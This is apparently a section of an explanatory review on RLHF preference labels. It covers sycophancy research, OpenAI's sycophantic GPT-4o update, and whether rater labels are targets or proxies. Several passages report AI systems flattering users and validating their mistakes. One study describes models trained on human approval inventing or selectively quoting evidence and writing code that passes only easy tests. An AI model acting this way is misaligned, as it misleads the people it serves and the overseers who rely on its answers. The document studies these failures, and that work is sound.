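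The raters' role may explain some of the differences between datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters are users judging answers in their own conversations, HH-RLHF's crowd workers chose as if they were the user, and Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about differing values. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who write a request and then judge the answers reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they hold the user's mistaken belief themselves. The large Chatbot Arena margin fits this explanation, but the datasets also differ in their topics and answers. A cleaner test would randomly assign raters to judge answers to their own requests or to someone else's.

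### Agreement in an AI judge's instructions

Shapira and colleagues suggest that written rules or oversight by other models could avoid the biases of human raters. But an AI judge also needs instructions, and these can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values, such as empathy and honesty, for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and selected 20. They had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

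For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. They tested each copy on about 3,300 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. After 1,000 training steps, copies trained to show a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for copies trained to show its opposite and 37.89% for a copy trained with a neutral rubric. For all 20 values, the copy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the copy trained to show its opposite. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

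The average difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. This is consistent with optimisation gradually amplifying a small bias in the reward. However, the researchers had looked for troublesome values, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens. A developer can at least read a rubric and delete a bad instruction.

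### Sycophancy before anyone compares answers

If raters' choices were the only cause of sycophancy, models that had not yet learned from preferences would not be sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families. Some were base models, which had learned only to predict text. Others had also learned to imitate good answers, and some of these had then learned from preferences.

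The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model already deferred to such claims, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training changed how strongly the models responded, but mostly didn't change which claims influenced them more. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two claims, the same claim had more influence on the base and finished models.

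In the other, the user objected after the model had answered correctly. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, but the finished models gave up more than half of the answers they had been least certain of. This capitulation therefore appeared after the base stage, but not always because of preference training. Among the Tülu 3 models, it was most common after training to imitate answers, and preference training reduced it, whereas among the OLMo 2 models it increased at every stage.

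Counting changed answers can understate how much a user's suggestion affects a model. Yao and colleagues measure a model's lead, the log-odds by which it favours its own answer over the one the user suggests, and the push, the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a push of 1.5, and the finished model has a lead of 4 and a push of 3. Only the base model switches, although the suggestion moves the finished model twice as far.

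In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against the usual explanation that preference training causes sycophancy. They tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks, giving nine comparisons. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models had also seen 7 to 43 times as many examples in imitation training as in preference training.

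The 92% figure overstates how much was settled before preference training, because a model that ignored the user would still score around 50% on one benchmark, which counts how often a model sides with the user when given two options. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% on it before preference training and 92.0% after. Measured from 50%, only 83% of its final lean towards the user was there before preference training.

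In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also tested OLMo 3 but reached a different conclusion from Yang and colleagues. The table compares their results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Test of OLMo 3 | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a short objection (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% |
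| Drops a correct answer after increasingly forceful rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Sides with the user's opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging a user who wants advice (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |

Preference training increased sycophancy on all four tests, but the increase was large only for short objections. Before that training, forceful rebuttals with reasons and citations already overturned most of the model's correct answers, so a further increase there would have been harder to see.

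The rise didn't come from raters who liked agreement either. OLMo 3's developers generated much of its preference data without human judgments, by labelling a large model's answers "chosen" and a small model's answers "rejected". Blank and colleagues found that the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, though its answers in the data were no more agreeable. When they reversed the labels and trained OLMo 3 again, it gave in only 0.6% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples barely helped. Preference training can apparently pass on a difference between the models that wrote the answers, even if nobody can see it in any single comparison.

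### How much of the dispute is about words

Some of these researchers disagree because they use "sycophancy" for different things. Yao and colleagues point out that earlier studies that put the user's opinion in the question found sycophancy in base models, while studies of objections in conversation found that it grew with later training. Both findings can be true. The Meta study shows that counting agreement with correct users as sycophancy also makes preference data look worse than it is.

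The word "cause" is also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues mainly ask how much sycophancy exists before preference training, while Shapira and colleagues ask when preference training adds more. A model whose sycophancy rate rises from 80% to 84% during preference training supports both the argument that most of the sycophancy came earlier and the argument that preferences made it worse.

The open models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, apart from a few larger ones that Yao and colleagues used as a check, and much of their preference data came from other models. The results therefore provide little evidence about how far the human labels inside large companies favour agreement. Preferences may also influence a model at the imitation stage, before its own preference training. Yang and colleagues note that stronger models that had already gone through preference training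 wrote many of the answers used at that stage.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of one of its own failures. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

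According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Unlike a hired rater, a user who clicks thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own request, often about their own life.

Changing the weights on two reward signals can reverse what training rewards, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose an agreeing answer scores 0.3 lower than a correction on the main signal and 0.5 higher on users' ratings. With weights of 80% and 20%, its combined score is 0.14 lower, and training at β = 5 reduces agreeing answers from 30% to 18% of all answers. With equal weights, its combined score is 0.10 higher, and the same training increases them from 30% to 41%.

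OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, its other automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

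This is the clearest public case of user feedback apparently making a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, but it rests on a company's early assessment of its own product. OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that adding a short profile of the user before a message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, without any further training.

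### Why flattered users give good ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In a set of disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed the user's behaviour 51% of the time.

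The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the supportive version ended up about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

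Across the experiments, participants also rated supportive answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some described it as objective or honest. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward supportive answers, even though they made people less willing to apologise.

Each participant saw only one version, so the ratings are not preference labels. The critical version expressed outright disapproval of the user. The experiments had no neutral version because people often read neutral answers as support. A tactful answer that acknowledged the user's feelings and then disagreed might have been rated much higher than the critical one.

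In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The findings of Cheng and colleagues suggest that measuring long-term satisfaction by return visits could also reward flattery. A user may lose a friend after a chatbot persuades them not to apologise, and still rate the advice highly.

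## Whether a preference label is the target or a proxy

A preference label is the target if the developer wants answers that people choose, but a proxy if the developer wants answers that are true, useful or in the person's interests. For example, a user who rates flattering advice highly has accurately recorded that they liked it, and the label is wrong only if the developer wanted to know something else. Some researchers reject both descriptions because they doubt that raters always have a preference before they are asked.

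### Who holds which view

Few researchers explicitly defend the view that a preference label is the target, but ordinary practice often comes close to it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) quotes this as an example of treating preferences as the goal. The phrase also modestly described what the training had done. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so they didn't think that whatever a rater chose was right. The public votes on Arena come closer to treating the label as the target, because the winning answer there is the one the voter picked.

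Lambert calls preference data a "proxy signal", which developers use because nobody can write a formula for what people value. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct (R*), whether a person with limited time approves of it (R-human), and the score the reward model gives it (R-train). In RLHF, the score is therefore a proxy for approval, which is itself a proxy for correctness. A better reward model narrows the gap between R-train and R-human, but even a perfect one would leave the gap between R-human and R*.

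The third view comes from psychology and economics. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels record no preference, and that others record one the rater formed on the spot. Lambert and colleagues mention behavioural economists who go further and treat "preference" as a convenient way for researchers to summarise habits, duties, social norms and legal limits.

### Could the rater be mistaken?

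One way to decide whether a particular preference label is the target or a proxy is to ask whether the rater could have been mistaken, and by what standard.

| Answers compared | Could the rater be mistaken? | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A brisk email and a warm one | Only about somebody else's taste | What the sender would like |
| Two dates for a battle | Yes | The historical record |
| Rest or exercise for a painful knee | Yes, about the effects | Medical evidence, then the patient's priorities |
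| Helping with a risky request or refusing | Yes | The developer's rules and the harm to others |
| Two replies on whether to raise taxes | Yes about the facts, but perhaps not about the conclusion | Evidence for the facts, and no agreed standard for the rest |

A user who picks a warm email for their own use gives a label that is about as close to the target as possible. If a paid rater picks the same email, the label is a proxy, because the rater is guessing what a stranger would like.

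In the knee case, a single preference label combines the medical question with the patient's priorities. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant trained on such labels could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

People may accurately report what they want from a model and still be the wrong people to ask about when it should refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories. The users are right about what they would enjoy, but the survey leaves out the writers. Raters can also penalise refusals heavily. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating more than any other fault they examined.

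On a political question, a rater who picks the reply that favours their own party has made a mistake if the developer wants neutral replies, but has chosen correctly if the developer wants replies that users like. Neutrality can also be hard to recognise. One participant in the PRISM study gave one neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of both 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind at the time.

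*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal standard that depends on the trained model instead of the answer: the ideal labels for a fixed set of comparisons are those that would produce the best trained model. Suppose a rater compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff route is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will still make steering errors, a label that favours that route may lead it to drive off the cliff.

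By this standard, a rater can choose the better of two answers and still be mistaken. For instance, a rater might choose a bold diagnosis that happens to be right over advice to see a doctor. A model that can't diagnose reliably may learn only to be bold. Dandekar and colleagues also found that changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities could change their choices. To avoid such mistakes, raters would need to know how capable the model will be after training, which even its developer may not know.

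### When the factual label is the proxy

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether it is safer to collect facts and leave opinions out when labelling for rules about what people may wear, eat, keep or write. They wrote four fictional rules, each modelled on real ones. An object broke a rule if it had any of three features.

| Setting | Forbidden features | Extra violations from factual questions |
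|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or pictures; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Large; poorly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15–20 points |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscenity | Under 8 points |

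For each setting, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments. They had 20 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judge each item in each condition. In the factual condition, people answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes. In the rule condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked which features justified their verdict. Nobody worked in both conditions for the same rule.

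The two methods should logically agree, but the factual questions produced more violations on average in all four settings. The researchers also compared the two sets of 20 verdicts for each object and found a statistically significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the forum comments. The test allows up to 5% false alarms, so chance alone could produce the comment figure, and the evidence for comments rests on the difference in averages. The gap was much wider for disputed objects. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the rest, 63% received significantly different verdicts.

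Combining three answers could create part of this gap. If people wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, the factual method will wrongly flag about 14% of harmless objects as violations. But people in the rule condition reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so combining answers can't explain the whole gap. A third group answered the factual questions after learning the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, and their labels still differed from the rule verdicts. Asking for the features before the verdict made no significant difference.

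Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. Suppose a wrong accusation is c times as bad as a missed violation. A careful judge should then find a violation only if its probability is above

c / (1 + c).

If a wrong accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for accusing someone is 50% confidence. If a wrong accusation is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. Someone who thinks a dog is 60% likely to count as large would therefore call it large in a survey but would not bar its owner from a building because of its size. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

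They then trained models on each set of labels and compared the models' judgments of new objects with those of people who had read the rule. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels found too many violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For forum comments, using a larger language model raised accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on rule verdicts instead raised it by 5.5%. Results for the comments varied a good deal between training runs.

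The health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need gave better results with a more direct measure of illness. This case complicates that lesson, because the description of the dog is a proxy for the person's verdict, which is the target. Replacing the verdicts with a checklist to make the system more objective would make it harsher than the people it was meant to imitate.

That conclusion assumes the goal is to imitate how people judge. A landlord who wants the rule applied literally could regard giving the benefit of the doubt as an error, and the factual labels might then be better. The participants were also online workers applying invented rules, and their verdicts had no real consequences. School staff or landlords deciding real cases might be stricter or more lenient.

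### When a past decision is the target

The same reasoning applies to some decision labels. A loan approval is a proxy because the lender wants repayment, and a later default can show that the loan officer was wrong. If a forum wants software to apply its rules as its moderators do, the moderators' past rulings are direct, if imperfect, records of the target, and no later event will show whether a comment was obscene.

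Past moderation decisions are imperfect labels because moderators can fall short of their own standard. A moderator who is tired or dislikes the author may make a ruling they would reverse on a second look. The target is the ruling they would make with enough time and without prejudice, but the record contains only the one they made. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting new judgments under conditions that limit bias instead of copying historical ones.

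Collecting new judgments can be cheap for simple cases. Balagopalan and colleagues paid about $24,000 before tax for 480,000 judgments, or about 5 cents each, including those from the group that was told the context. Having several judges rehear a parole case would cost far more, and the new judges might share the old ones' prejudices.

Some decisions combine a prediction with a value judgment. A bail judge estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court and decides how much risk justifies keeping an unconvicted person in jail. Court records can show that the estimate was wrong, but not where the limit on acceptable risk should be. A model trained on outcomes can estimate the risk. A past release decision is evidence of where one judge set the limit, but only given how risky that judge believed the defendant to be.

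### Choosing what one does not want

Even when the target is a person's own preference, the preference inferred from their choices, which economists call a revealed preference, can be wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been the right response.

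Their mathematical model divides a user of an online platform into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one triggers an urge for more. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to continue, and it also decides whether to visit the platform at all. The platform has data only on how long the user stays.

Suppose the thoughtful self wants five videos per visit on average. Each video is worth 1.5 while the thoughtful self still wants more and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is worth 1. The five wanted videos therefore have a net value of 2.5. If each video makes the impulsive self want another with probability p, the user watches an average of p/(1 − p) further, unwanted videos, and each wastes time worth 1.

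| Chance that a video hooks the user | Videos per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 8 | −0.5 |

A platform that maximises viewing time would keep making its videos more compulsive. Viewing time would rise until visits were no longer worthwhile, and the user's thoughtful self would then stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

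A platform can't tell from viewing time alone which kind of improvement it has made. Better videos could lead the thoughtful self to want six per visit instead of five. With no hook, the visit would again last six videos, but it would be worth 3 instead of 1.5. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes from misreading users' behaviour and would occur even without a profit motive.

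In the model, the thoughtful self's preferences count as the person's real ones. This is plausible for someone who regrets a lost evening, but some impulsive pleasures aren't mistakes, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that they all are. The model also fits some preference labels better than others. It fits poorly when a paid rater compares two answers about wool, because the rater isn't struggling to stop. Thumbs-up clicks and return visits are more like viewing time, because they come from people using the product for themselves.

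A developer can look for considered preferences by asking users again later. Someone who has sent the email, followed the recipe or had the difficult conversation knows more about which answer was better than they did when they first read the answers. Such labels would arrive slowly, and many users wouldn't reply. The labels would still be self-reports, which flattery can distort.

### Standards in place of preferences

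Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better-informed preferences would still be the wrong goal. They say a preference only ranks one option above another, and that this ranking comes from values such as honesty or health and from reasons for weighing those values in a certain way. A model that learns the ranking without the reasons may have no basis for choosing in an unfamiliar case.

They also argue that preferences can be incomplete. A person might have to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom. The person may be unable to say which is better, yet not think the two are equally good. A reward model gives every option a number, so it always implies a ranking or an exact tie. A good assistant would help the person understand the choice and leave it to them.

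Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards that suit its role, much as people expect certain conduct from a doctor or a librarian. They say RLHF already does this to some extent, because raters receive instructions to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. On this reading, raters' choices are evidence about a standard, and training can use them without making them the goal.

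Defenders of preferences can cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's choices, and the AI system's too, satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's goal must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the axioms assume preferences are complete. They also point out that the theorem most naturally concerns what is good for each person, while raters usually judge something narrower, such as which reply follows the instructions. Adding up these narrower judgments does not necessarily maximise what is good for people.

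A more practical defence is that learning preferences often works. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for limited tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people can usually trade cost against comfort or quality. Their objection applies mainly to assistants that help with many parts of someone's life over a long time.

Standards also don't remove disagreement. Somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone affected should negotiate it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even if raters agree on the word "helpful", it can mean informative to one, supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater may be perfectly consistent, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the disagreement. A company that writes the standard itself can settle such disputes quickly, but users may then get the company's idea of good help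 instead of their own.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the argument and adds that preference labels record preferences at one point in time, while users and the world keep changing after the model is trained. Written standards also go out of date, but a developer can revise a document faster than it can collect new comparisons.

### Preferences made up when someone asks

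Some evidence that a label may be neither target nor proxy comes from opinion surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers. Many apparently had no opinion but gave one anyway. Other experiments found that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in preference data, though their figures probably overstate how common they are.

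In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page labeled the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants reported only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which contained factual errors, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

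This is weaker evidence against preference labels than it first appears. The participants had already made their choices, and ordinary labelling software doesn't swap them. A person can have a good reason for choosing an answer and forget its wording a minute later. The page also showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare the two again. Some of their explanations matched the answer they had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so some who said nothing had still noticed something.

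The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on the reasons raters give after choosing. Developers increasingly collect these explanations to learn why raters made their choices. If people can fluently defend an answer they rejected, some of their explanations for real choices are probably made up too. Asking raters to state their criteria before they see the answers, which is close to what Wu recommends, would make it harder for them to invent reasons later.

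A preference formed on the spot can still be useful. Someone who chooses a short answer in 75% of the situations where they see it has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such labels can be reasonable. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to unfamiliar questions about values, and to comparisons where neither answer gives a person a reason to care.

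### When approval and correctness part

If preference labels are proxies for truth, training on them could raise approval without making answers more accurate. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of this by having one group of crowd workers mark errors in 900 texts, such as article summaries and product descriptions, while another group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered the ratings, but by much less than refusals did.

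The researchers then instructed models to write either cautiously or with authority, and collected ratings of 1,500 more texts. They checked a subset themselves, with 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality (0.68), though assertive answers might have been better in other ways. Because the researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the texts, their labels are less independent than an outside expert's would be.

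Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same level of perceived quality. They called this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

A year later, Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with up to three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

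| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model from public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. After RLHF, the story model more often invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote less readable code, some of which passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The time limits made judging difficult, since most people need 15 minutes to read a story of about 5,000 tokens.

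Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the story experiments (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training code had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded, and training could teach the model to be persuasive but not to be correct.

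Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, replaced the language model with a newer one that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but does not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

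They did not repeat the human judgments, the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The programming result is now the better evidence that approval can rise without correctness. The researchers rewarded the model for passing easy tests, which they chose to imitate how their judges checked code, so it had little reason to handle difficult inputs.

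The two sets of results are consistent. Training on approval improves accuracy when correct answers are within the model's reach and the judge can recognise them. When either condition fails, persuasion may be the easier way to gain approval. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. They doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong the incentive is in ordinary training with paid raters.

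### What developers use instead

A developer who regards preference labels as a poor proxy can replace some of them. Each replacement introduces a different proxy.

| Replacement | What the new label records | How it can miss the target |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Whether an answer passes a test | The test covers only part of the task |
| AI judge with written principles | Which answer the judge thinks fits them better | The judge misreads a principle, or the principle is bad |
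| Rubric | How many listed criteria an answer meets | Important qualities are missing or have the wrong weight |

Automatic checks work best where a program can recognise success, as in mathematics. Lambert also describes checking whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g, which doesn't measure whether the poem is good. In the programming experiment, each problem came with 34 tests on average, and training used only the two simplest. Using more tests would have made the label a better measure of whether the program worked, but even the full set wouldn't have measured whether another person could maintain the code.

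Written principles let a developer state part of the target directly. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the revisions. A model can also use the principles to choose between two answers, which produces preference labels without a human rater. The developer can correct a bad principle, but the labels still depend on how the model applies the principles.

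AI judges have weaknesses too. Wu had 15 models choose between answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always noticed, while the rest accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead pushed the models to change their verdicts, the median model did so 91% of the time. An answer that insists on its own correctness might have a similar effect in ordinary labelling, even though nobody argues with the judge. Simple software errors can also make labels wrong. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, went unnoticed for months, and that correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

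A rubric divides the judgment into parts. For a question about a medicine, it might award one point each for the right dose, a warning about side effects, advice on when to see a doctor, and clear language. An answer with a dangerous dose could then score three out of four. The developer can prevent this by making the dose count for more or failing any answer that gets it wrong, but only if they foresee the problem. Rubrics can also reward the wrong thing by design, like the one for social harmony that included an instruction for a judge to avoid contentious corrections.

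A rubric that asks whether certain features are present and then combines the answers resembles the factual condition in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment. People who judged the whole object against the rule reached different verdicts, which suggests that using a rubric could also change the verdict. The experiment involved human judges and rule violations, so it doesn't show that rubrics distort an AI judge's view of a chatbot's answers. A developer could test this by having experts score the same answers twice, once with a rubric and once as a whole.

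Sources from 2026 give only a partial picture of current practice. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models, largely because human data is expensive and hard to collect. No developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data and its collection methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends addressing confident but wrong answers with fact-checking, expert labels and sources the model can consult. Where helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, it recommends guidelines for the specific policy and labels for individual rules.

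Ghafouri and colleagues say that preference labels remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even as developers make more use of rewards that a program can verify. The labels are easiest to justify for personalisation, since there is no better standard for the tone of a user's own email than the user's choice. They are harder to justify for safety, because whether an answer is harmful doesn't depend on the rater's taste, so a rater who prefers a harmful answer can be mistaken.
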